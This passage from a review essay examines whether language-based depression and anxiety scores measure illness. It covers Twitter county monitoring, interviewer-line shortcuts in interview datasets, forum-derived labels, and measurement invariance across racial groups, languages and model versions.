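The scores also changed with the news. The team used lists from two news outlets to identify 14 weeks of 2020 with major events. In those weeks depression scores rose by an average of 23 per cent and anxiety scores by 16 per cent, while in the other weeks they fell by 8 and 6 per cent. After the murder of George Floyd, depression scores and Gallup's sadness figures both rose. But a tweet mourning a killing can raise the score whether or not its writer is depressed, so a rise after bad news is weak evidence that the scores track illness.

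The last test compared the scores with a dozen county statistics, including household income, the share of graduates, violent crime, suicide and overall mortality. The language scores and Gallup's answers correlated with these statistics in similar ways, though Stony Brook Medicine puts the language scores 10 percentage points ahead. Some of that lead probably comes from sample size again, because a noisy survey average correlates less with other measures. Some may come from education, which Plank and colleagues warn can affect how people write whether or not they are depressed.

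### Do language models read a population better?

The team said it chose word lists because researchers had validated them more widely on individuals and because running a language model over a billion tweets would have taken far more computing power. It expected language models to replace the word lists in later versions.

There was already some evidence on how much a switch might help. Garcia, Pellert and colleagues (2021), in *Social media emotion macroscopes reflect emotional experiences in society at large*, compared two years of British tweets with a weekly survey of about 2,000 people by the pollster YouGov. They scored 1.5 billion tweets with LIWC word lists, and a random 10,000 tweets a day with a classifier built on RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. They registered their predictions for the word lists before the second period began. The table shows the correlations between the weekly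 Twitter scores and the survey.

| Emotion in the survey | Word list, to October 2020 | Word list, later months | RoBERTa, to October 2020 | RoBERTa, later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | .69 | .67 | .64 | .65 |
| Scared | .78 | .47 | .79 | .30 |
| Happy | .30 | .04 | .58 | .55 |

The language model was far better at measuring happiness but no better with sadness or fear, which are closer to what a depression or anxiety score should capture. Correlations of .6 or .7 may be near the practical limit. Garcia and colleagues point out that two weekly American election polls in 2020 correlated at only .66 on support for Joe Biden and .53 on support for Donald Trump.

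Garcia and colleagues also found that tweets with sad words were 75 per cent more likely than others to refer to a third person, so many people were apparently writing about somebody else's sadness. They think this may help explain why Twitter tracks the whole country's mood so well even though its users aren't typical of the population. That could be an advantage for population monitoring, but it means the average doesn't reflect only the users' own moods.

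Hand-made word lists are worst at measuring positive states. Kjell and colleagues report that LIWC's positive-emotion list and a list of words rated for happiness both correlated negatively with Gallup's life-satisfaction figures across 1,208 counties. Models trained on county survey results do much better, and their correlation with life satisfaction has risen from .37 to .54 as methods have improved. Income alone correlates at .35.

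In *Extracting Affect Aggregates from Longitudinal Social Media Data with Temporal Adapters*, Ahnert, Pellert and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on to Meta's Llama 3 8B for each of 35 weeks, using that week's tweets from a panel of 21,576 British users. They gave the model YouGov's question about mood and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. The probabilities for "scared", "sad" and "happy" rose and fell with the survey results. Those for "optimistic" moved in the opposite direction, as did the optimism scores from an ordinary BERT-based classifier, so people probably express optimism differently on Twitter than they do to a pollster. The classifier did slightly better overall where the two could be compared. But the new method can use any survey question without labelled examples, and it tracked boredom and frustration, for which the classifier had no category.

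### Has anyone replaced the word lists for counties?

County-level research has only partly switched to language models. Mangalik and colleagues' 2025 follow-up still used the word-list scores for anxiety. It compared the nine weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case in each of 361 counties, leaving a week's gap on either side. Anxiety rose by an average of 1.13 standard deviations of a county's own scores, compared with an average change of −0.02 around randomly chosen dates. But the first cases all fell within the same ten weeks, when the whole country was alarmed, so it's hard to say how much of the rise was a response to the local case.

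The researchers used embeddings only to predict the size of each county's jump. They ran every tweet through RoBERTa and averaged the resulting 1,024 numbers by user and then by county. A ridge model given only a county's earlier anxiety scores predicted the jump with a correlation of .709. Adding the embeddings didn't change that correlation, and with another type of model it lowered the correlation from .760 to .734. This doesn't show how well embeddings would measure anxiety itself, because here they served only as a general description of each county.

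In *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index*, Iacus, Jain and colleagues (2025) replaced the word lists with a model that labels text, rather than with embeddings. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4,581 tweets whose labels human coders had checked. The model then labeled 2.6 billion American tweets from 2013 to 2023 for 46 aspects of well-being, including depression. The labeling took more than a million hours of processor time. Each county's monthly depression score is the average intensity of the tweets that express something about depression, and a separate figure gives the share of tweets that do.

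The tweet-based depression score is lower in more rural counties, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reports that the share of adults with at least 14 days of poor mental health in a month is higher there. Iacus and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to stronger stigma and poorer internet access, which would keep rural people from expressing distress on Twitter. They therefore describe their index as measuring how much people express depression rather than how many have it.

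That explanation is plausible, but Iacus and colleagues had no separate measure of stigma, and almost any mismatch with a survey could be explained the same way. When they allowed for rurality and year, counties with more distress in the CDC data did have higher depression scores. But most of that model's fit came from differences between years, so this is modest evidence that the index ranks counties correctly. The Stony Brook team hoped to use tweets to avoid the stigma that makes people under-report mental illness in surveys, but if Iacus and colleagues are right, stigma affects tweets too.

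Iacus and colleagues also lacked several of the earlier safeguards. They averaged over tweets instead of people, didn't remove automated accounts and couldn't weight users by age or sex. Their data cover only the 1 to 2 per cent of tweets that include a location.

Other work applies language models to social media for different purposes. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) uses a transformer to compare the depressive symptoms that people with self-reported ADHD and autism write about. *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models* (2026) uses large language models to assess depression risk. Nobody seems to have published a weekly county series that combines language-model scores with averaging by person and demographic weights.

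### Whether the monitoring can continue

The Stony Brook team acknowledge that they tested their scores in only one country and over two years. Because words change their meaning, they want researchers to validate the scores again before using them for other years, countries or platforms. They also had no diagnoses, so they can't say whether the people who used depressive language would meet the criteria for depression, or whether a rise in the scores means a rise in cases. They recommend that health officials use the scores alongside surveys.

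Google Flu Trends shows what can happen without such checks. It estimated flu cases from web searches and at first detected outbreaks up to a week before the CDC, but in 2013 its estimates were nearly double the official figures. Kjell and colleagues blame its reliance on keywords, which couldn't separate people with symptoms from people worried about bird flu. They expect models that use context to do better. Mexico's national statistics institute already runs a public dashboard of regional mood based on Twitter data.

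Data access may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of model. In 2023, Twitter ended the free access that academic researchers had relied on, and the archive that Iacus and colleagues used stops on 12 July of that year. The published county scores therefore describe the past, although the method's main promise was to track mental health in near real time. The Stony Brook team mention Reddit and Mastodon as other sources of public text, and one group has already placed more than 1.5 million Reddit users in a state and city. But even with 2.2 million Twitter users, only 366 counties had enough people in a week to meet the Stony Brook team's standard.

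## Do the scores follow the illness or the way the data were collected?

A model may predict depression labels well by picking up differences in how researchers collected the data, rather than effects of the illness. For example, an interviewer may have asked the depressed participants extra questions, or all the depressed texts may have come from one forum. Cross-validation can't expose this, because the same differences appear in both the training and test data.

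### The interviewer's half of the conversation

The best-documented case is DAIC-WOZ, the interviews that Lee and colleagues used for their 23 ratings. An animated interviewer called Ellie talks with 189 Americans, and a hidden human operator chooses her lines from a stock of 191. The depression labels are scores on the PHQ-8 questionnaire, not diagnoses. Researchers have used DAIC-WOZ as a standard benchmark for nearly a decade, although *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) leaves out ten sessions with faults such as missing interviewer lines or labels that contradict the PHQ-8 score.

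Several groups had reported better results when their models were given Ellie's lines as well as the participant's, and attributed this to the questions giving context to the answers. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected another reason. They trained two models separately on the participants' words alone and on Ellie's words alone. The models were a Longformer, which is a transformer for long documents, and a graph network that links words to the interviews in which they occur. Neither method involved prompting.

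They measured accuracy with the F1 score. For the depressed group, this combines precision, the share of flagged people who are depressed, with recall, the share of depressed people whom the model flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Burdisso and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the depressed group and for the others, then averaged the two scores to get the macro-F1.

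The Longformer scored .72 on the participants' words and .84 on Ellie's, while the graph network scored .85 and .88. The researchers then used Ellie's lines on purpose, counting a person as depressed only if both versions of the graph network classified them as depressed. This method scored .90, the highest anyone had reported from the text of these interviews.

The evaluation set has only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people, so the graph network's scores of .85, .88 and .90 correspond to five, four and three mistakes. With three mistakes, the model identifies 10 of the 12 depressed people and wrongly flags one of the other 23, which gives an F1 of .87 for the depressed group and .94 for the others. The Longformer's improvement from nine mistakes to five is better evidence that Ellie's lines help, but the difference is still only four people.

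Ellie's lines can predict depression because they depend on what the participant has just said. In the second half of the interview, Ellie asks about past mental-health problems, including whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression. A yes leads to follow-up questions. In one interview that Burdisso and colleagues examined, the graph network based its decision on only four questions from this stretch. A Longformer trained on the second half of Ellie's lines scored .84, the same as one trained on all of them, while one trained on the first half scored .60.

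The shortcut has some predictive value, since people with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now. But a model that relies on it will tend to flag a recovered patient and miss a depressed person who has never seen a doctor. It would also fail in a clinic where the interviewer asks everyone the same follow-up questions.

### Three sets of interviews

*When Consistency Becomes Bias* (Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on two more collections. E-DAIC has 275 interviews in the same format, but software runs Ellie without a human operator. ANDROIDS has interviews with 116 Italians, 64 with a clinician's diagnosis of depression and 52 controls of similar age, gender and education. Its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The table gives macro-F1 on the development interviews, averaged over five folds for ANDROIDS. The researchers also used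 these interviews to choose each model's settings.

| Interviews | Longformer, participant's words | Longformer, interviewer's words | Graph network, participant's words | Graph network, interviewer's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | .79 | .98 | .93 | .97 |
| DAIC-WOZ | .71 | .73 | .85 | .88 |
| E-DAIC | .67 | .65 | .70 | .74 |

In ANDROIDS, the few words spoken by a near-silent interviewer were enough to identify the patients almost perfectly. The graph network relied mainly on questions about family, work and the past week. Watawana and colleagues attribute this to the structure of the interview, but interviewers who knew which people were patients may also have spoken to them differently. The transcripts may also contain clues to who was a patient, because the researchers had to use speech recognition to transcribe the interviewers in ANDROIDS and E-DAIC. In one E-DAIC excerpt,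 the interviewer's transcript includes "Thanks for watching!", the kind of phrase that such software tends to insert when nobody is speaking.

On the official test interviews for DAIC-WOZ, the graph network still did slightly better with the interviewer's words than with the participant's (.62 against .59), but the Longformer did much better with the participant's (.68 against .53). On the official test interviews for E-DAIC, the Longformer scored .56 with the interviewer's words and .40 with the participant's. Calling everybody healthy would score about .43, given the share of depressed people in that collection. So the advantage of using the interviewer's words doesn't always carry over to new interviews. Good scores from the participant's words alone don't always carry over either, since the graph network's score on DAIC-WOZ fell from .85 to .59.

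Watawana and colleagues recommend leaving out the interviewer's lines, or at least checking where in the conversation a model finds its evidence. Models given only the participant's words drew on the whole interview rather than a few fixed moments, which Watawana and colleagues take as a sign of genuine language cues. That is reasonable but not conclusive, because the answers can reveal the questions. When a participant in one E-DAIC interview replies "therapy is useful", a model can infer without the interviewer's line that the conversation has turned to treatment. *Psychologically-Grounded Graph Modeling for Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) accepts the criticism of DAIC-WOZ and points to newer collections such as PDCH, which pairs real psychiatric consultations with a standard clinical depression rating.

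### Labels from forums and declared diagnoses

Diagnosing thousands of people is expensive, so many studies of online text use substitutes. Some treat everyone who posts in a depression forum as depressed. Others search for statements such as "I was diagnosed with OCD". *MindSET* (2025) does this with a search pattern that earlier work found to be 96.4 per cent accurate, and treats the results as true labels because no clinical records are available. That figure measures how accurately the pattern detects the statements. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) notes that the label captures an action on social media and not a verified diagnosis.

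Shewcraft (2025), in *Algorithmic Classification of Psychiatric Disorder–Related Spontaneous Communication Using Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether embeddings can tell disorders apart, using the forum where each post appeared as its label. The data were 37,195 Reddit posts from seven forums, for ADHD, anxiety, bipolar disorder, borderline personality disorder, depression, PTSD and schizophrenia. GritLM, a model with 7 billion parameters, turned each post into an embedding, and a classifier built from many small decision trees predicted the forum. It was right for 73 per cent of posts, while always guessing the depression forum would have been right for 31 per cent. For separating each forum from the other six, the AUC ranged from .89 for borderline personality disorder to .97 for ADHD.

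Author overlap can't explain much of this, since 97 per cent of the posts had different authors and nobody posted in more than one of the forums. Topic is a bigger concern. Shewcraft removed posts that named their own forum's condition, but not posts that named another one. This created a new clue, because any remaining post containing the word "anxiety" had to come from a forum other than the anxiety forum. Medicine names also remained, and those alone could identify many ADHD posts.

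Shewcraft acknowledges that the embeddings may partly sort posts by theme, since PTSD posts may mention traumatic events more often and ADHD posts learning difficulties. Shewcraft also notes that themes can have diagnostic value, as paranoia does in schizophrenia. This is fair, since psychiatrists also listen to what patients talk about. But every label is a forum name, so the study shows that embeddings separate forums without establishing whether they separate disorders or how much of the accuracy comes from symptoms. Two people with the same symptoms who chose different forums would get different labels.

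Telling ill people from healthy people can be even easier. In one collection in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026), the control posts come from forums on subjects such as politics, sports and bicycle touring, while common phrases in the mental-health posts include "panic attack" and "my psychiatrist". A model could score very well on this collection without learning anything about how depressed people write.

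The best test of substitute labels is to apply models trained on them to diagnosed patients. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019) did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, using word counts and LIWC categories rather than embeddings. They trained three models on Twitter users with different substitute labels and a fourth on clinically diagnosed patients. They then tested all four on distinguishing 20 other patients from 9 healthy people.

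| Label in the training data | People with the label | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a schizophrenia charity | 861 | .95 | .20 |
| Declares a diagnosis | 412 | .80 | .38 |
| Declares a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 153 | .85 | .51 |
| Has a clinical diagnosis | 68 | .76 | .82 |

The model with the best score on its own data did worst on patients. Its AUC on patients was .20, which means it usually ranked healthy people as more likely to be ill than patients. It had learned how a charity's followers write, and these include carers, professionals and campaigners. It treated words such as "stigma" and "mental health" as signs of schizophrenia and swearing as a sign of health, but some patients swore a lot or wrote about travel and hobbies.

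The test had only 29 people. Because 99 per cent of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook, the change of platform must explain some of the drop, and it also gave the patient-trained model an advantage. Still, a fall from .95 to .20 is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a model's accuracy on forum-type labels can be a poor guide to its accuracy on patients.

One response is to rely on users' declared diagnoses but discard their posts about illness. *Not Just Depressed* (2018) removed bipolar users' comments on bipolar and general mental-health forums, and grouped the rest by topic. *Exploring Profiles of Cognitive Distortions Associated with Mental Health Disorders* (2026) uses SMHD, a Reddit collection that also drops posts containing mental-health terms. Removing these posts makes the task harder and the result more informative, but people who announce a diagnosis online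 may still differ from those who don't.

### Masking words and separating authors

Researchers can also test for shortcuts by removing a suspected clue and measuring how far accuracy falls. Masking, for example, replaces words such as "depression" with a neutral marker. *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (Boulila, Varone and colleagues, 2026) combined three BERT-type models trained to sort Reddit posts by forum into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal thoughts. Masking the names of conditions, which appeared in 45 per cent of the test posts, lowered macro-F1 from .844 to .753. The score for schizophrenia fell furthest, from .764 to .537, although it was based on only 75 test posts. The score for depression fell from .758 to .711, and the score for suicidal thoughts hardly changed.

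Some of that drop may come from the masking itself, because the models had never seen posts with gaps. Boulila and colleagues therefore prefer the score on posts that never named a condition, which was .792. By that measure, condition names account for a modest part of the accuracy. But masking a list of names leaves the subject of a post intact, including any mention of medicines and symptoms.

*MATCHA* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses posts from disorder forums on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, and from the same communities' ordinary timelines. Masking the name of the disorder lowered macro-F1 only from .953 to .936 on the forum posts and from .842 to .833 on the timelines. The gap between forum and timeline scores is several times larger than the effect of masking, so the forum posts must contain many clues besides the name.

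The timeline score is more encouraging because it suggests that these users differ from others even when they write about everyday life. But Jin and colleagues found their comparison users by searching for everyday words such as "breakfast" and "shopping", so a model may partly be recognising people who post about such topics. They describe the task as predicting membership of a community, not a diagnosis.

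A different shortcut arises when the same material appears in both the training and the test data. A model can recognise a writer whose posts are in both, and it can also recognise copied posts. The collection that Boulila and colleagues used included 113,081 altered copies of posts, added to enlarge it. After an ordinary random split, half of the test posts shared an original with a training post. Boulila and colleagues kept all versions of a post on the same side of the split, but couldn't check whether the two sides shared authors. They cite a study in which splitting by original post, and oversampling only the training data, cut macro-F1 from about .96 to .67.

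In *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?*, Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues (2018) tested the leading methods of the time under realistic conditions and found that they barely beat the most naive guesses.

### An anxiety study that applied the tests

*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* combines several of these checks on 286,994 Reddit posts. Its 13-feature model uses no embeddings. The model's F1 was 89.3 per cent when each author's posts were all in either the training or the test data, and about 90 per cent when authors could appear in both. Most anxious authors had written only one or two posts, so little author-specific information could leak between the two sets. The control posts lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how thoroughly the study could separate their authors.

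Masking disorder words reduced F1 by only 0.6 points, even though 72 per cent of the anxiety posts and under 1 per cent of the controls contained them. This doesn't prove that the model is independent of keywords, as the study concludes, because none of its 13 features records which words a post contains. The word "anxiety" could affect the model's predictions only through a sentiment score, so masking it was bound to change little. Masking would be a far more demanding test of a model that uses embeddings.

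The model did almost as well with first-person pronouns alone, which the study attributes to the self-focused attention of anxious people. The choice of forums could also explain this result. Half of the posts came from anxiety forums, where people describe their own problems, and the controls came from general forums such as r/AskReddit, where people ask others questions. "I" and "my" would be more common in the anxiety forums even if their members were not anxious.

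The study also compared 17 people with high PHQ-8 scores and 18 with low scores from the DAIC-WOZ interviews. Nine of the 12 usable features differed in the same direction as on Reddit. If each direction were a coin toss, nine or more would match about 7 per cent of the time, so this is weak evidence that the features reflect distress more generally. Only three features differed significantly in both settings, and all three measured sentiment. The difference in pronouns was not significant in the interviews.

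### Swapping feature sets

Word categories are attractive because they are easy to understand. If depressed people score higher on "negative emotion," a researcher can readily use that to explain why a model works. But a category can describe a group accurately and still contribute nothing to a prediction.

Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, separated the two roles using five English and Chinese collections, including DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC. They started with models that already used embeddings of the speech, and in one version embeddings of the transcripts too, then added either the LIWC categories or one of three substitutes. The first substitute mixed the categories mathematically so that most of the information survived but no number stood for a named category. The second gave each participant another person's LIWC profile.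 The third was random values drawn separately for each category. If LIWC helps because of what it records about a particular person, the real profiles should improve the predictions more than the swapped ones.

Adding LIWC barely changed macro-F1, which rose by .002 in one set-up and fell by .008 in another. Real profiles scored .008 higher than swapped profiles in the first set-up and .001 lower in the second. Giving participants somebody else's transcript embeddings lowered the score by .082, so the procedure can detect a larger loss when features matter. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction, but with only five collections the smallest possible p-value was .0625, so the study couldn't have reached the usual threshold. Yeh and colleagues reasonably call their result limited evidence, not proof that LIWC is useless.

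In the descriptive results, depressed people in the two American interview collections used more words for negative feelings, the body and death, but self-focused language showed no stable pattern across the five collections. Yeh and colleagues suggest that interviews and consultations may limit how people refer to themselves in a way that free writing doesn't. High pronoun use may therefore mark distress in some kinds of text and not in others.

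### What prompted text avoids

A defender of language-based assessment can reply that most of these failures come from badly chosen data. In the study by Gu and colleagues, everybody answered the same written questions, so a model could not use follow-up questions or forum topics to tell who was ill. The final test on new volunteers also removed most of the risk of leaks between training and test data.

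This defence is strong, but it covers only part of the problem. The volunteers who joined because of a reported diagnosis may have differed from the rest in schooling or in their experience of talking about treatment. The interviewer effect could also return in adaptive tests, where each question depends on earlier answers, so a model that reads the whole exchange could learn from the questions alone.

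People posting online aren't all answering the same question, so researchers who study their posts lack that protection. They can train models on prompted answers and then score online posts, but such models lost much of their accuracy on Plank and colleagues' Reddit users. Other precautions help, such as getting questionnaire scores from the writers, keeping each writer's posts in either the training or the test data, and choosing controls from the same forums.

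Topic is hard to separate fully from illness because depression changes what people write about. Someone who can't sleep may post about insomnia, and deleting those posts would remove evidence of a symptom along with a topic cue the model may be relying on. Following the same people over time would be more informative. If someone recovers while still posting in the same forum, their score should fall if it measures depression and stay about the same if it only reflects the forum.

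## Do the same markers hold across groups, languages and model versions?

A score that tracks depression closely in one sample can be misleading in another. Black and White Americans, or French and Chinese speakers, may express the same level of depression differently, and the language model that produces the scores may change between measurements. Psychologists call a measure invariant if a given score corresponds to the same level of the construct in every group.

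### Baselines and slopes

Let $\theta_i$ be person $i$'s true level of depression and $g$ the group that person belongs to. In the simplest model, the score is

$$S_i=\tau_g+\lambda_g\,\theta_i+\varepsilon_i$$

The baseline $\tau_g$ is the average score of group members who have no depression. The slope $\lambda_g$ is how many points the score rises with each unit of depression, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The measure is invariant if the baseline, the slope and the spread of the errors are the same in every group. William Meredith's standard definition from 1993 is more general and requires people with the same true level to have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to.

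| Group | Baseline | Slope | Score of a mildly depressed person (θ = 4) | Score of a severely depressed person (θ = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| C | 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 5 |

People in group B score three points higher than equally depressed people in group A. A researcher comparing the averages would wrongly conclude that B is more depressed. Changes over time in B are still accurate, because someone who improves from θ = 12 to θ = 4 drops eight points, just as in A. In group C the same improvement lowers the score by only two points, which a clinician could easily mistake for noise. A severely depressed person in C also scores lower than a mildly depressed person in A.

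Most studies report only how well a score correlates with a questionnaire within each group. This can't reveal a different baseline, because adding three points to everyone in B leaves the correlation unchanged. If $\sigma_\theta$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ are the spreads of true levels and errors, the correlation between score and true level is

$$r_g=\frac{\lambda_g\sigma_\theta}{\sqrt{\lambda_g^2\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

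A low correlation can therefore come from a shallow slope, from noisy scores, or from a group whose members are all about equally depressed. To separate baseline from slope, researchers can regress the score on the questionnaire total, group membership, and the product of total and membership. The membership coefficient estimates the difference in baselines between groups, and the product coefficient estimates the difference in slopes.

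Emotion models appear to have different baselines for different dialects. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared Los Angeles-area tweets in General American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 25 per cent of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60 per cent of those in AAVE. The models' anger ratings also followed swearing more closely than those of annotators from the community did. A distress score that relied on such a model would start too high for people who write in AAVE.

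### Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether depression markers hold across groups. It found that Black and White Americans differed both in their baseline use of the markers and in how strongly the markers were related to depression. The study included 868 American Facebook users, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender, who completed the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their status updates.

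Using LIWC word counts, Rai and colleagues first confirmed the familiar pattern that, across the whole sample, more depressed people used "I", "me" and "my" more often, and less depressed people used "we" more often. But when they allowed the relationship to differ by race, use of "I" rose with depression only among White users. Black users said "I" more overall, and about equally often whatever their level of depression. Treating frequent use of "I" as a sign of depression would therefore score Black users too high on average and would not show which of them are depressed. Use of "I" varied by a similar amount in both groups, so too little variation among Black users does not explain the missing link.

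They also looked at 23 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative emotion and correlated with the PHQ-9 in the whole sample. Five of them, including self-criticism, worthlessness and despair, correlated with it only among White users. The other 18 showed no significant difference by race, although detecting a difference between two slopes takes much more data than detecting a single slope.

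The researchers then trained models to predict PHQ-9 scores from each group's posts and tested them on unseen users from both groups. One set of models used word features (words and short phrases, LIWC categories and topics), and the other used BERT embeddings. The table shows correlations with the PHQ-9.

| Features | Trained on | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|---|
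| Word features | White users | .39 | .13 |
| Word features | Black users | .20 | .13 |
| BERT embeddings | White users | .35 | .10 |
| BERT embeddings | Black users | .16 | .06 |

Penn Today, the news site of the University of Pennsylvania, where the lead researchers work, describes the model as more than three times less predictive for Black users. The gap in variation explained is larger. Word features accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in PHQ-9 scores among White users and 2 per cent among Black users, and using embeddings didn't narrow the gap.

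Surprisingly, the table shows that models trained on Black users' posts did no better among Black users than the model trained on White users. If Black users expressed depression as consistently as White users but in different words, a model trained on their own posts should have picked up those words. Replacing a mostly White training sample with a mostly Black one would therefore probably not have solved the problem. Weighting a sample to match the population would not solve it either, because that changes how much each group counts, not how well the score works within it.

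Rai and colleagues offer several explanations. Sunny Rai told Penn Today that researchers may need more data to learn Black users' patterns. Both models had similar amounts of data, so this explanation holds only if depression shows up in more varied or subtler ways in Black users' posts. Rai also suggested that perceived stigma may keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. In that case, the slope might be close to zero on Facebook but steeper in private answers to a direct question, and a study like the one by Gu and colleagues could test this. Depression may also affect features the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice or speaking rate. For the finding on "I", the researchers cite work in cultural psychology suggesting that European Americans tend to see the self as independent, while Black Americans combine that view with another.

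Matching on age and gender still allows the groups to differ in schooling and income, so Rai and colleagues' claim that their matched design rules out other variables is too strong. The analysis also treats PHQ-9 scores as the true level of depression in both groups. If the questionnaire worked differently for Black respondents, that would account for some of the gap.

Nobody seems to have repeated the matched design since, and *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, a later study of personal memories, still describes the finding as emerging evidence. The closest follow-up is *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025), which compares the accuracy and bias of embedding-based models and prompted language models. It also explores reducing the bias with fairness constraints for the embedding models and examples in the prompt for the language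 models. It lists differences in vocabulary, grammar and turn-taking among the possible causes of racial gaps. Turn-taking matters in an interview but not in a Facebook post, so the size of a gap may well depend on the kind of text.

### Pronouns and prompts in other languages

The link between "I" and depression also varies by language and task. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*, a study of Korean speech, found no significant link between first-person pronoun use and the severity of depression. Korean speakers often leave out "I" when the subject is obvious, which could weaken the link, as may the fact that all the participants had bipolar disorder. *Language Use in Chinese University Students With Depressive Symptoms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that students with depressive symptoms used more first-person singular pronouns when recalling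 a bad memory, but not a good one. Chinese speakers can also omit the subject, so this feature of grammar can't fully explain the difference between the studies.

Negative words are more consistent. They were more common among the depressed participants in both of those studies and in *Detecting depression in speech using verbal behavior analysis*, which used LIWC to compare depressed and healthy speakers from Northern Ireland, Italy and Russia. But a difference in the same direction in each country does not establish invariance. Depressed Italians and depressed Russians may both use more negative words than their healthy compatriots, yet detecting depression may require a different cutoff in each country.

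Comparing published accuracies doesn't show whether the same markers hold across languages. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis, reports a pooled accuracy of 77 per cent for studies in English, lower than for Chinese or other languages, but the studies also differed in their participants and questions. Accuracy differed more by type of conversation than by language. It was 84 per cent for structured clinical interviews and 70 per cent for free conversations between patients and therapists.

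*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of language alone by prompting GPT-4o and Qwen3 to sort matched English and Chinese versions of social media posts into four levels of depression. GPT-4o's accuracy was nearly the same in the two languages, at .446 and .433. But the models underestimated severity more often in Chinese and overestimated the milder cases less. The Chinese ratings were therefore lower across the range, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed.

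### Four cohorts, four languages

The broadest multilingual study of speech, by Cortal and colleagues, clustered transcripts in their original languages. The table shows how strongly the clusters were related to depression or suicide risk in each cohort. Eta squared (η²) is roughly the share of variation in a score that lies between clusters, and Cramér's V runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the cluster fully determines the outcome).

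| Cohort | People | Outcome | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| French general population | 1,338 | PHQ-9 score | η² = .19 |
| Italian patients and controls | 116 | Clinician's diagnosis of depression | V = .74 |
| Chinese patients and controls | 52 | Clinician's diagnosis of major depression | V = .55 |
| Spanish outpatients and volunteers | 90 | Any sign of suicide risk | V = .27 |

The Spanish result is probably noise. Cortal and colleagues got a V of .50 from their main run, but the average over repeated runs was .27, and they call the finding exploratory. With a yes-or-no outcome, $k$ groups and $n$ transcripts, chance alone produces a V of about $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$. For their 58 transcripts and at least five groups, that is about .26 or more.

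The Italian and Chinese figures are well above chance, but they come from samples that favour large differences between patients and controls. The Italian recordings are the ANDROIDS interviews, in which Watawana and colleagues could identify patients almost perfectly from the interviewers' few words, so the Italian figure may partly reflect how the interviews went. In the Chinese cohort, patients had to score above 10 on the PHQ-9 and controls had no personal or family history of mental disorder, so the sample lacked the borderline cases that make detection hard.

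Age, sex and education also shaped the groups. The groups formed from French participants' descriptions of their last 24 hours differed in age (η² = .27), with the youngest group talking about internships and colleagues and the oldest about cooking, cleaning and television. This age difference was larger than the difference in depression between the groups formed from answers to the best question, which asked about feelings and sleep. Education differed between groups for every question except the one about a negative past event. The most depressed group, with an average PHQ-9 score of 13.4, had an average age of 25, so its language may partly reflect the worries of young adults.

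Cortal and colleagues tested whether age, sex and education explained the link between group membership and depression in the French cohort, the only one large enough. Group membership accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in PHQ-9 scores, and age, sex and education together for 5 per cent. After adjustment for those three, group membership still accounted for 22 per cent. This is good evidence that differences in average depression between young and old don't explain the link. The adjustment allows average depression to vary with age, but it assumes that a given way of speaking indicates the same difference in depression at every age. The sample was also highly educated, with 69 per cent of assessments coming from people with long higher education.

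The study can't show that a score means the same thing in French and Chinese, because it produced no common score. Each cohort had its own groups, questions and clinical measure. Transcription may add another difference, since the speech recogniser makes more errors in Mandarin than in the three European languages. Cortal and colleagues found that high-risk groups in all four cohorts described negative emotions, impaired functioning and strained relationships, but they present this as preliminary. Testing whether a score means the same thing across languages would require the same questions, questionnaire and scoring rule in each one.

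### When the language model changes

The same equation applies when $g$ stands for a version of the language model instead of a group of people. A patient whose depression hasn't changed could get a different score because of a model update.

Scores built on one model's embeddings can't simply be applied to another's. Only the distances and angles between texts carry meaning, and rotating the whole space changes the individual numbers but preserves those distances and angles. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) state formally in *The Proxy Presumption* that, under idealised assumptions, training without labels determines a representation only up to an arbitrary rotation.

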